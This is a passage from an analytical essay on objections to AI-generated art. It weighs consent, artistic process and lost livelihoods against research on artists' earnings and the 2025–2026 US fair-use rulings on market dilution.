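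Neither main explanation covers this objection, because both are about what generators do to other artists. In Sanderson's argument, the person who misses out is the one using the generator. Getting permission from every artist in the training data wouldn't give her the practice she skipped. What she misses isn't scarce, either, because one person's growth as a writer leaves just as much for everybody else. Sanderson would presumably be delighted if his whole audience went home and wrote terrible novels. (That wouldn't cost a bestselling novelist much, so it doesn't prove that his motives are pure.)

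Sanderson's view also differs from the simplest process objection, that a work lacks something if no person made it. He has no problem with Data, the Star Trek android, so an AI that grew through making art might satisfy him.

An obvious difficulty for Sanderson's argument is that nobody has to use a generator. A commenter in the forum thread *We Are The Art* points out that people who can listen to professional recordings still take piano lessons because of what playing does to them. Sanderson worries that artists could disappear, as steel drivers did once machines did their job. But that is a worry about displacement, because fewer people will be able to spend years becoming novelists if nobody pays novelists any more. His argument here depends partly on lost livelihoods again, even though they matter to him for what people become by earning them.

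The argument also doesn't apply to many generated pictures. A teacher who generates an illustration for a slide would never have spent years learning to draw it, so she hasn't missed any growth. And Freeman seems to have learned something by using AI, since he had never opened his computer's command line before he built his program. Sanderson could reply that Freeman had already been making art for thirty years. Sanderson claims that people who haven't done the hard part themselves won't have the skill to refine a model's output.

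Some writers think Sanderson should focus on the audience rather than the artist. One of them argues in the forum thread *Brandon Sanderson* that art is mainly for communicating with an audience and moving it. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport bases a second process objection on this idea. He argues in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art* that an artist uses a page or a canvas to pass a complex state of mind to someone else. He finds it absurd to read a novel by a language model, which on this view offers only an imitation of that contact. Newport's objection explains better than Sanderson's why someone who has never wanted to paint might feel cheated by a generated picture. It is weaker against Sheridan, who used AI to express something about misogyny.

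Other artists also locate the value of art in the making. The illustrator Christoph Niemann, quoted by Willison (2025), says that new ideas come to him when he is lost or stuck, and that he can't make art "when I'm excluded from the most crucial moments". The writer Joseph Earp says in FlowingData's *If computers do everything* (2025) that the artist is "the person who makes, not who has made". Niemann and Earp both do creative work, so a sceptic could suspect them of protecting it. Pope Leo XIV doesn't depend on commissions, but he too has repeatedly criticised AI's effects on human creativity. One of the Christie's exhibitors, Yavuz (2026), replied to him in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*.

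Sanderson's speech is better as an argument than as evidence of what causes hostility. He says his stomach turned when he considered how well AI could imitate human songs and prose, and that he found the reason while writing the speech. He may have found a reason he likes rather than the one that caused his reaction. He also says only that he would "still be concerned" about a model trained without copyrighted work, so permission might make him much less hostile.

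### Whether permission changes anyone's mind

If consent is what matters to many objectors, some of them should have accepted Firefly, and a few people did accept it on those grounds. Đuđić writes in *Surprise! Adobe Stock creators aren’t thrilled* that the staff of the photography site DIYPhotography argued about Firefly when Adobe launched it. Some thought the training was fine because the contributor agreement allowed it, while Đuđić thought it legal but unethical. The contributor who complained on Adobe's forum in 2025 got two replies along the same lines. One was that Adobe pays people whose pictures it selects for training. The other was that the agreement gives Adobe the rights, and that anyone unhappy can delete their pictures.

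A contract or a payment seems to have satisfied these people. But they may never have objected to Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, in which case it did not change their minds. Deleting pictures does not undo their use in models already trained on them.

The novelist Andrea Bartz continued to oppose AI after being paid as a lead plaintiff in a class action against the AI company Anthropic over its use of books. The case led to what she calls the largest copyright recovery in history. In *I gave an anti-AI speech at a massive industry event*, Bartz describes attacking AI from the stage when a thriller writers' organisation honoured her for it. Her continued opposition is compatible with caring mostly about consent, because winning money in a lawsuit is different from being asked for permission.

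Someone who objects to a licensed model may also not know or believe that it is licensed. Nobody can tell from a picture what the model was trained on. Knowing that the picture was made in Firefly isn't enough either, because Adobe has been adding other companies' models to the product, as Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option* discusses. An artist who remembers the Midjourney pictures has good reason to distrust later promises that the training data is clean.

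Public disputes also give a misleading impression of how common each reaction is. Reporters covered the Calgary residency because so many people were angry about it, and they rarely cover an exhibition of AI art that nobody minded. A designer who signs a petition leaves a public record, while one who drops an objection and starts using Firefly usually doesn't announce it. Photoshop users made more than 150 million images with a Firefly feature in its first two weeks, according to VentureBeat. Some of them may have been waiting for a generator they could use with a clear conscience. Others may not have cared how Adobe trained it, or may have disliked the training and used it anyway.

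## The larger supply of images and how each position answers it

Photoshop users made 150 million images with Firefly in two weeks. Finished pictures have become easy to produce, but this doesn't show that those users can now do an illustrator's job. A publisher pays an illustrator for her judgement about what the picture should look like as well as for her technical skill, so generators could make finished pictures abundant without making good judgement any less rare.

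### What generators have made abundant

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested whether artists are better than other people at using an image generator. They compared 50 professional artists, who averaged 22 years in visual art, with 49 laypeople of similar education and English ability. Everyone used the same version of Stable Diffusion. In the copying task, participants had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words that would reproduce a picture they were shown. In the creative task, they tried to produce a picture as different as possible from the one shown, although the opening words of their prompt were fixed.

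Software then scored how similar each result was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies scored about 0.03 higher than the laypeople's, when typical scores were around 0.9, and the gap in the creative task was about 0.02. Whether someone was an artist explained about 3% of the variation in copying scores and 1% in the creative task.

The gap would presumably have been enormous if the participants had used pencils instead of a generator. Nobody in the experiment drew by hand, so we can't tell exactly how much the generator narrowed the gap, but it seems to have removed most of the artists' technical advantage.

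The experiment is much less informative about judgement. Participants chose their favourite of four generated versions each time, and artists chose no better than laypeople, but the four were usually so alike that the choice made little difference. The software also measured how similar two pictures were, not how good they were. None of the participants had to make the kind of decision an illustrator makes when choosing which of twenty ideas suits a particular novel.

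Some of that judgement may be getting easier to automate too. Eisenmann and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write requests for the same tasks. It did about as well as the artists at copying and slightly better on average at the creative task. People still produced the best individual results, though, and GPT-4o's pictures were more alike. Both models are now old, and a current generator might leave artists an even smaller advantage or reward careful requests more.

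Even if anyone could make good pictures, it might not follow that anyone could take part in art. In Art Style, the philosopher and violinist Ksenija Savčić argues roughly as follows:

1. People who say that generators democratise art believe that the pictures are artworks, and that making them is a way of taking part in artistic practice.
2. A generated picture doesn't have the usual history of an artist solving problems. To call it an artwork, they have to hold that only its appearance matters, or that it means whatever viewers take it to mean.
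3. Artistic practice depends on shared standards for judging what an artist was trying to do and how well she did it.
4. So the view that makes generated pictures count as art also does away with the practice that newcomers were supposed to be joining.

Savčić's main example is Botto, a project launched in 2021. Its software writes random prompts, makes about 4,000 pictures a week and selects 350 for members to vote on. The winner goes to auction. The developers expected Botto to make categories such as artist and curator obsolete, but they have since decided to give it a programmed personality. Savčić takes this decision as an admission that art needs artists, though it could also be marketing.

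The second step is plausible for Botto but less so for someone who spends weeks working with a generator. Savčić says critics study how an artist solved a problem partly so that other artists can use the solution. Another collage artist could learn from how Paul Freeman, the artist in residence in Calgary, accepted and rejected variations. So her argument works best against the idea that typing a request is enough to make someone an artist.

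Savčić's argument also doesn't apply to most of the new images, because someone like a teacher who needs a picture for a slide isn't trying to join artistic practice. If Savčić is right, new makers gain less than enthusiasts promise, but buyers still gain just as much.

### What has happened to pay and jobs

In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Christos Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, finds little sign so far that AI has reduced American artists' earnings. He compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, where exposure is the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or help with. It is about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, and 0.04 for dancers. If AI were pushing down artists' pay, earnings in the more exposed occupations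 should have fallen behind those in the less exposed ones after late 2022.

In federal payroll data for 2017 to 2024, they didn't. The estimates are slightly positive and too small to distinguish from zero. Some highly exposed occupations added jobs more slowly than others in 2023, but the differences were modest.

Payroll data leave out freelancers, so Makridis also used a Census Bureau survey that includes them. Artists in exposed occupations earned a little more in 2023, and some of that gain faded in 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly, starting in 2022, and stayed high. Writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that AI may be leading artists to try more versions and do more coordinating without earning more on average. An artist who goes from 40 hours a week to 42 for the same income earns about 5% less per hour.

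*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a survey of 378 professional visual artists conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, gives a much bleaker picture. Of those who answered, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, 75% that it had made their jobs or clients less secure, and 90% that it had reduced their opportunities to earn. At least a third must therefore have lost opportunities without reporting a fall in income, perhaps because they found other work or worked more hours.

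These percentages are probably too high for artists in general. Jiang and colleagues recruited at an artists' convention and through the social network of the first author, an illustrator, and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. People with a bad experience had more reason to answer, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. An illustrator whose client stops calling may also not know whether the client switched to a generator or ran out of money. Some respondents were sure of the cause, though, including an art director who wrote, "They fired me". One illustrator had gained customers who wanted handmade work.

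Studies of online marketplaces don't depend on artists' own explanations. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock-image platform that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. For legal reasons, the platform kept AI images out of markets for pictures involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam used those markets as a comparison group to separate the effect of AI images from other changes on the platform.

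| Monthly figure | Change after AI images were allowed |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% |
| Sellers of non-AI images | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |

Sales of non-AI images fell substantially, so buyers were choosing AI images instead of handmade ones and photographs. They also bought more images overall, and a more varied selection. Because the number of new images grew faster than sales, sales per new image fell by about a fifth. The platform sets all prices, so photographers couldn't respond by charging less.

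Non-AI sellers survived better in markets for pictures of people, perhaps because a picture of an identifiable person needs that person's legal release, but in small niche markets production shifted almost completely to AI. The figures don't cover what happened to the sellers who left. Some may have lost a livelihood, while others may have been selling holiday photographs on the side.

Work also declined elsewhere. Eisenmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Demirci and colleagues that found significantly fewer advertisements for image-making jobs on freelance platforms after image generators appeared. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examined artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, who hadn't made AI their main tool. After the launch of a prominent generator, illustrators posted significantly less and their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were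 less affected because generators had trouble keeping characters looking the same from one panel to the next, a weakness that may not last.

### Why averages can hide illustrators' losses

Makridis's results and the artists' reports can both be right. Suppose illustrators make up 10% of a country's artists and each loses 30% of her income, while every other artist gains 2%. If they all started with equal incomes, the average falls by only 1.2%, which a survey could easily miss. Even within illustration, the losses may be concentrated. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies China's leading platform for commissioning art, where the sudden leak of an image generator made anime-style pictures notably cheaper to produce than other kinds.

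The exposure scores are also a poor guide to who competes with image generators. They measure exposure to language models, and composers score well above animators. An illustrator's main task is drawing, which these scores may largely leave out. If so, Makridis could have counted some of the worst-affected artists as only moderately exposed, which would make the effect on exposed occupations look smaller.

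A freelancer who loses half her commissions usually still counts as a working artist rather than as unemployed. If she gives up and becomes a teacher, she may drop out of the figures for artists. If the lowest-paid artists leave, the average earnings of those who remain can rise. Goldberg and Lam found signs of such departures among stock-image sellers. The quality of new non-AI images went up, which they attribute to weaker artists leaving.

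Makridis's data stop in 2024, and Jiang and colleagues began their survey in October 2025. That gap could also affect their findings, because Makridis expects employers to cut back on hiring and contracts before they cut wages.

This evidence does not show that most illustrators have lost income. But an unchanged average income across all artists is weak evidence against an illustrator who says hers has fallen. Her account is also weak evidence of how dancers' incomes have changed.

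### Gains to buyers and what displaced artists are owed

People who think objections to AI art mainly defend scarce skill can point to large gains from the extra supply. Buyers on the stock-image platform found more pictures they wanted. Dean (2023) illustrated *AI is not the real enemy of artists* with a generated photograph of Socrates taking a selfie. He notes that he could have hired a photographer or bought a stock picture, and that by using AI he kept money from reaching another person. Someone else lost the money he saved, unless he would otherwise have gone without a picture.

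New makers gain less than you would expect from the number of new sellers. Generators let outsiders in by reducing the skill needed to make a picture, but that also means each newcomer has to compete with all the others. On the stock-image platform, about 940 extra sellers a month were sharing sales that hadn't grown nearly as fast as the number of pictures. People who enjoy making pictures still benefit, but most of the financial gain probably goes to buyers and the platform.

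Economists often ask whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Cheaper pictures may well pass this test, although Goldberg and Lam don't do the calculation. Passing it doesn't help an illustrator unless someone compensates her, so anyone who argues from the gains to buyers should also say what displaced artists are owed.

Goldberg and Lam suggest that their findings may support some compensation for the owners of pictures used in training. If the aim is to make up for work lost to AI, this would often pay the wrong people. A retired photographer with 20,000 pictures in the training data could be paid despite having no clients left to lose, while a young illustrator with no pictures in it could lose every commission she was counting on and receive nothing.

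A levy on generators could instead pay for help for artists who lost work because of AI. Identifying them would be hard, since artists often don't know themselves whether AI was the cause. The fund that ended the American musicians' strikes avoided this problem by paying for live concerts instead of compensating individuals for lost jobs. A similar fund could commission murals or picture books from illustrators. It would keep some of them practising their skill, though it wouldn't necessarily reach those who had lost the most.

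The amount owed is also debatable. Covering the training costs an illustrator can no longer recover would cost much less than replacing all her lost fees. In the book-cover example, an illustrator halfway through her career would lose $67,500 in future fees but would have at most $30,000 in training costs left to recover. Paying for retraining or a temporary income would cost even less.

### What the consent side can accept

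Someone who cares only about consent has no objection to a larger supply of images if every artist in the training data has waived her claims on fair terms, even if other illustrators lose many commissions. This position is consistent, but it offers nothing to most of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed. A different principle would have to justify anything they are owed for lost work.

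Many artists want to make the stronger claim that the company used their own work to replace them. On this view, if the company had no permission, the artists' lost business is part of the wrong, just as it is when a burglar uses a stolen van to put its owner out of business. The owner can complain about losing customers as well as the van, even though a competitor with his own van could have taken the same customers legally.

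The comparison is weak on causation because the burglar needed that van, while the company could have left out any one illustrator's portfolio and still taken her commissions. It did need artists' work as a whole, so the complaint makes more sense if artists make it as a group. They could say that the company took the work it needed from them in order to compete with them.

Even then, the lack of permission may have caused only part of the loss. Suppose an unlicensed generator takes over most cheap book covers in 2023, and a licensed one would have done the same in 2026. Using illustrators' pictures without permission then cost them three years of commissions, plus the licence fees they would have received. They would have lost the commissions after 2026 anyway. As licensed generators improve, artists can blame less of the displacement on the lack of consent.

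A defender of the consent view could reply that licensed generators might never have become good enough, because too many artists would have refused. In that case the larger supply of images depended on using artists' work without their consent, and all of the loss it caused them is part of the wrong. Whether licensed generators would have fallen short depends partly on engineering questions, such as how many pictures a good generator needs, and partly on how much companies would have offered for permission.

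### Separating artists' income from scarcity

Dean thinks the trouble comes from making artists sell their work to live, not from either side of the dispute. Artists then depend on other people being unable to produce the same work cheaply. Once art becomes a product, many people don't make any because they don't think they could compete, and professionals spend much of their time on jingles and restaurant decorations that they wouldn't choose to make. In his view, AI mainly threatens these professionals. Amateurs don't rely on the income, and a few artists can make what they like because collectors pay partly for their names.

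He proposes using the wealth AI produces to fund a basic income, larger public subsidies, a shorter working week or some mixture of these. He mentions OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal to tax companies and land and share out the proceeds. Artists could then make what they found meaningful and still pay their rent, despite competition from cheap pictures.

A basic income would answer the financial part of the scarcity objection, and since everyone would get it, nobody would have to decide who lost work because of AI. But the Pixiv illustrators also lost bookmarks, and a basic income can't give them back their audience, because people have only so much time to look at pictures. Someone who spent ten years learning to draw could receive a comfortable payment every month and still feel that nobody needs what she does.

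Dean's proposal doesn't answer the consent objection either. A person with a secure income can still object when a company uses her portfolio without asking. Dean describes the lawsuits against AI companies as an attempt to put the genie back in the bottle "under the pretence of copyright violation", which assumes the artists suing don't mean what they say. We could test that assumption by comparing artists who live on commissions with artists who have a secure salary from other work. If he is right, the second group should care much less about companies training AI on their work.

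The bigger difficulty is that Dean expects the change to take decades, but an illustrator who lost her clients in 2025 needs money now. Until a basic income exists, telling her that capitalism is the real problem gives her no reason to drop her claim against the company that trained its model on her work.

### Market dilution in the courts

American courts are dealing with a version of the same dispute. Training usually involves copying protected works, so a company without permission needs a defence, and the usual one is fair use. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) sets out the four factors that courts weigh:

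- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the market for the original or on its value

The fourth fair use factor traditionally concerns substitution, as when people buy a pirated copy of a novel instead of the novel. The theory of market dilution extends this factor, holding that a model can harm the market for the works it was trained on by flooding that market with new ones, even if none of the new works copies anything. The US Copyright Office discussed the idea in a pre-publication report on AI training released in May 2025 (Troutman, 2025). According to The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split*, the Office's view suggests that courts should consider how AI might erode the incentive to create,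 even before the full harm has happened.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about the theory within two days of each other in June 2025. Both cases were about books and language models, but the reasoning would apply to pictures.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and rejected the idea that competition from non-infringing works counts as harm. In his view, copyright protects authors from copying but not from competition. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the large settlement won by the novelist Andrea Bartz and the other authors came from Anthropic's use of pirated copies.

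In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no child can help millions of people produce endless competing books in minutes. Haas and Na's *A Temporary Victory* quotes his concern about "the rapid generation of countless works that compete with the originals". But Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence that this was happening to their books. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes him as adding that in similar cases "the plaintiffs will often win" if they bring better evidence about the market.

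Chhabria's remarks didn't decide the case. Three weeks later, Lee (2025) testified to a Senate committee and called them dicta, comments a judge didn't need to make to reach the result. Lee disagreed with the dilution theory and advised Congress to wait for the higher courts.

Goldberg and Lam's study is close to the kind of evidence that Chhabria wanted. Samuel Goldberg told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a central part of the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI depends on whether AI output substitutes for the human work that went into it. On the stock-image platform, AI images did replace human work, at least partly. But a court would also need to connect the lost sales to a particular company. The platform's AI images could have come from several generators, and a licensed generator hurts a photographer's sales no less than an unlicensed one.

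### The dispute in late 2026

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice told him that AI training is fair use and called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory. The department also argued that having to pay for licences would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). This argument is about the national interest, and would be just as true if artists had every right to be paid.

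Four weeks later, AI developers lost the first federal appeal about AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit appeals court held that ROSS, a start-up, had no fair use defence for using summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search engine. ROSS had advertised the engine against Westlaw and won over some of its customers. But the engine only retrieved passages from existing court opinions, so the case didn't involve a flood of new works. The ruling shows that a court will count harm from a direct competitor, which is a much older idea than dilution.

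Outsiders have filed 56 briefs in the OpenAI cases, 29 for the authors and publishers, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. At least 44 discuss dilution, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Publishers warn that AI-generated books built on their titles will cost them sales and visibility. Creative unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry about the company's models replacing them on Amazon. Authors Alliance, the writers' group that published Kang's article, calls the harm "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, can't stop others from selling romance novels that don't copy hers.

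The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that companies already buy and sell licences for AI training. This supports a different claim of harm, that a company deprives the owner of a licence fee when it trains on a work without paying. This claim suits the consent side better than dilution does, because an artist can lose the fee without losing any customers. Critics call it circular because the missing fee is a loss only if the artist already had a right to charge it.

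### Why dilution depends on the missing licence

Suppose two companies release image generators that work equally well, and illustrators lose a thousand commissions to each. The first company licensed all its training pictures and the second licensed none. An artist could use the dilution theory against the second company but not the first, which had permission to copy and so doesn't need a fair use defence. A court would therefore never consider how the first company's generated pictures affected the market.

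So the law would count a larger supply of pictures as a harm only when a company had copied protected work without permission. Even then, a displaced illustrator could sue the second company only if she owned the copyright in something it copied. That rules out artists whose work it never used and many who sold their rights to a client.

This combination looks odd to both sides. People worried about lost work will ask why a thousand lost commissions matter in one case and not in the other, while those worried about consent will ask why an artist should have to prove that the market suffered, since the company used her work without asking either way.

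One reasonable answer to the first question is that the law often ignores a loss from fair competition but counts the same loss when it results from a wrong. A shop can't sue a rival for attracting its customers, but it may be able to sue one that found them with a stolen customer list. The comparison is imperfect because a court can establish the theft of the list before counting the lost customers, whereas in a fair use case the lost sales help decide whether the copying was wrong at all. Chhabria's theory therefore needs both the market harm, which is a reason to require permission, and the lack of permission, which allows a court to consider that harm.

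Dilution is therefore a poor way to keep skill scarce. A company that loses in court can buy licences and continue, and its generator will take much the same work from illustrators as before. If licences were required in every case, as most online respondents to the British consultation wanted, the dilution theory would rarely matter. Generated pictures would cost somewhat more, and there would probably be fewer of them, but illustrators could no longer use the number of generated pictures as a legal argument.

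The theory could still change what artists are paid for a licence. If they can block training that floods their market, they have a reason to ask for enough to cover the income they expect to lose, instead of the few cents of value that a single picture adds to a model. One illustrator can't get that price, because the company can easily do without her pictures. A large group could, but American freelancers who agree on a common fee risk breaking antitrust law, which generally treats them as competing businesses.
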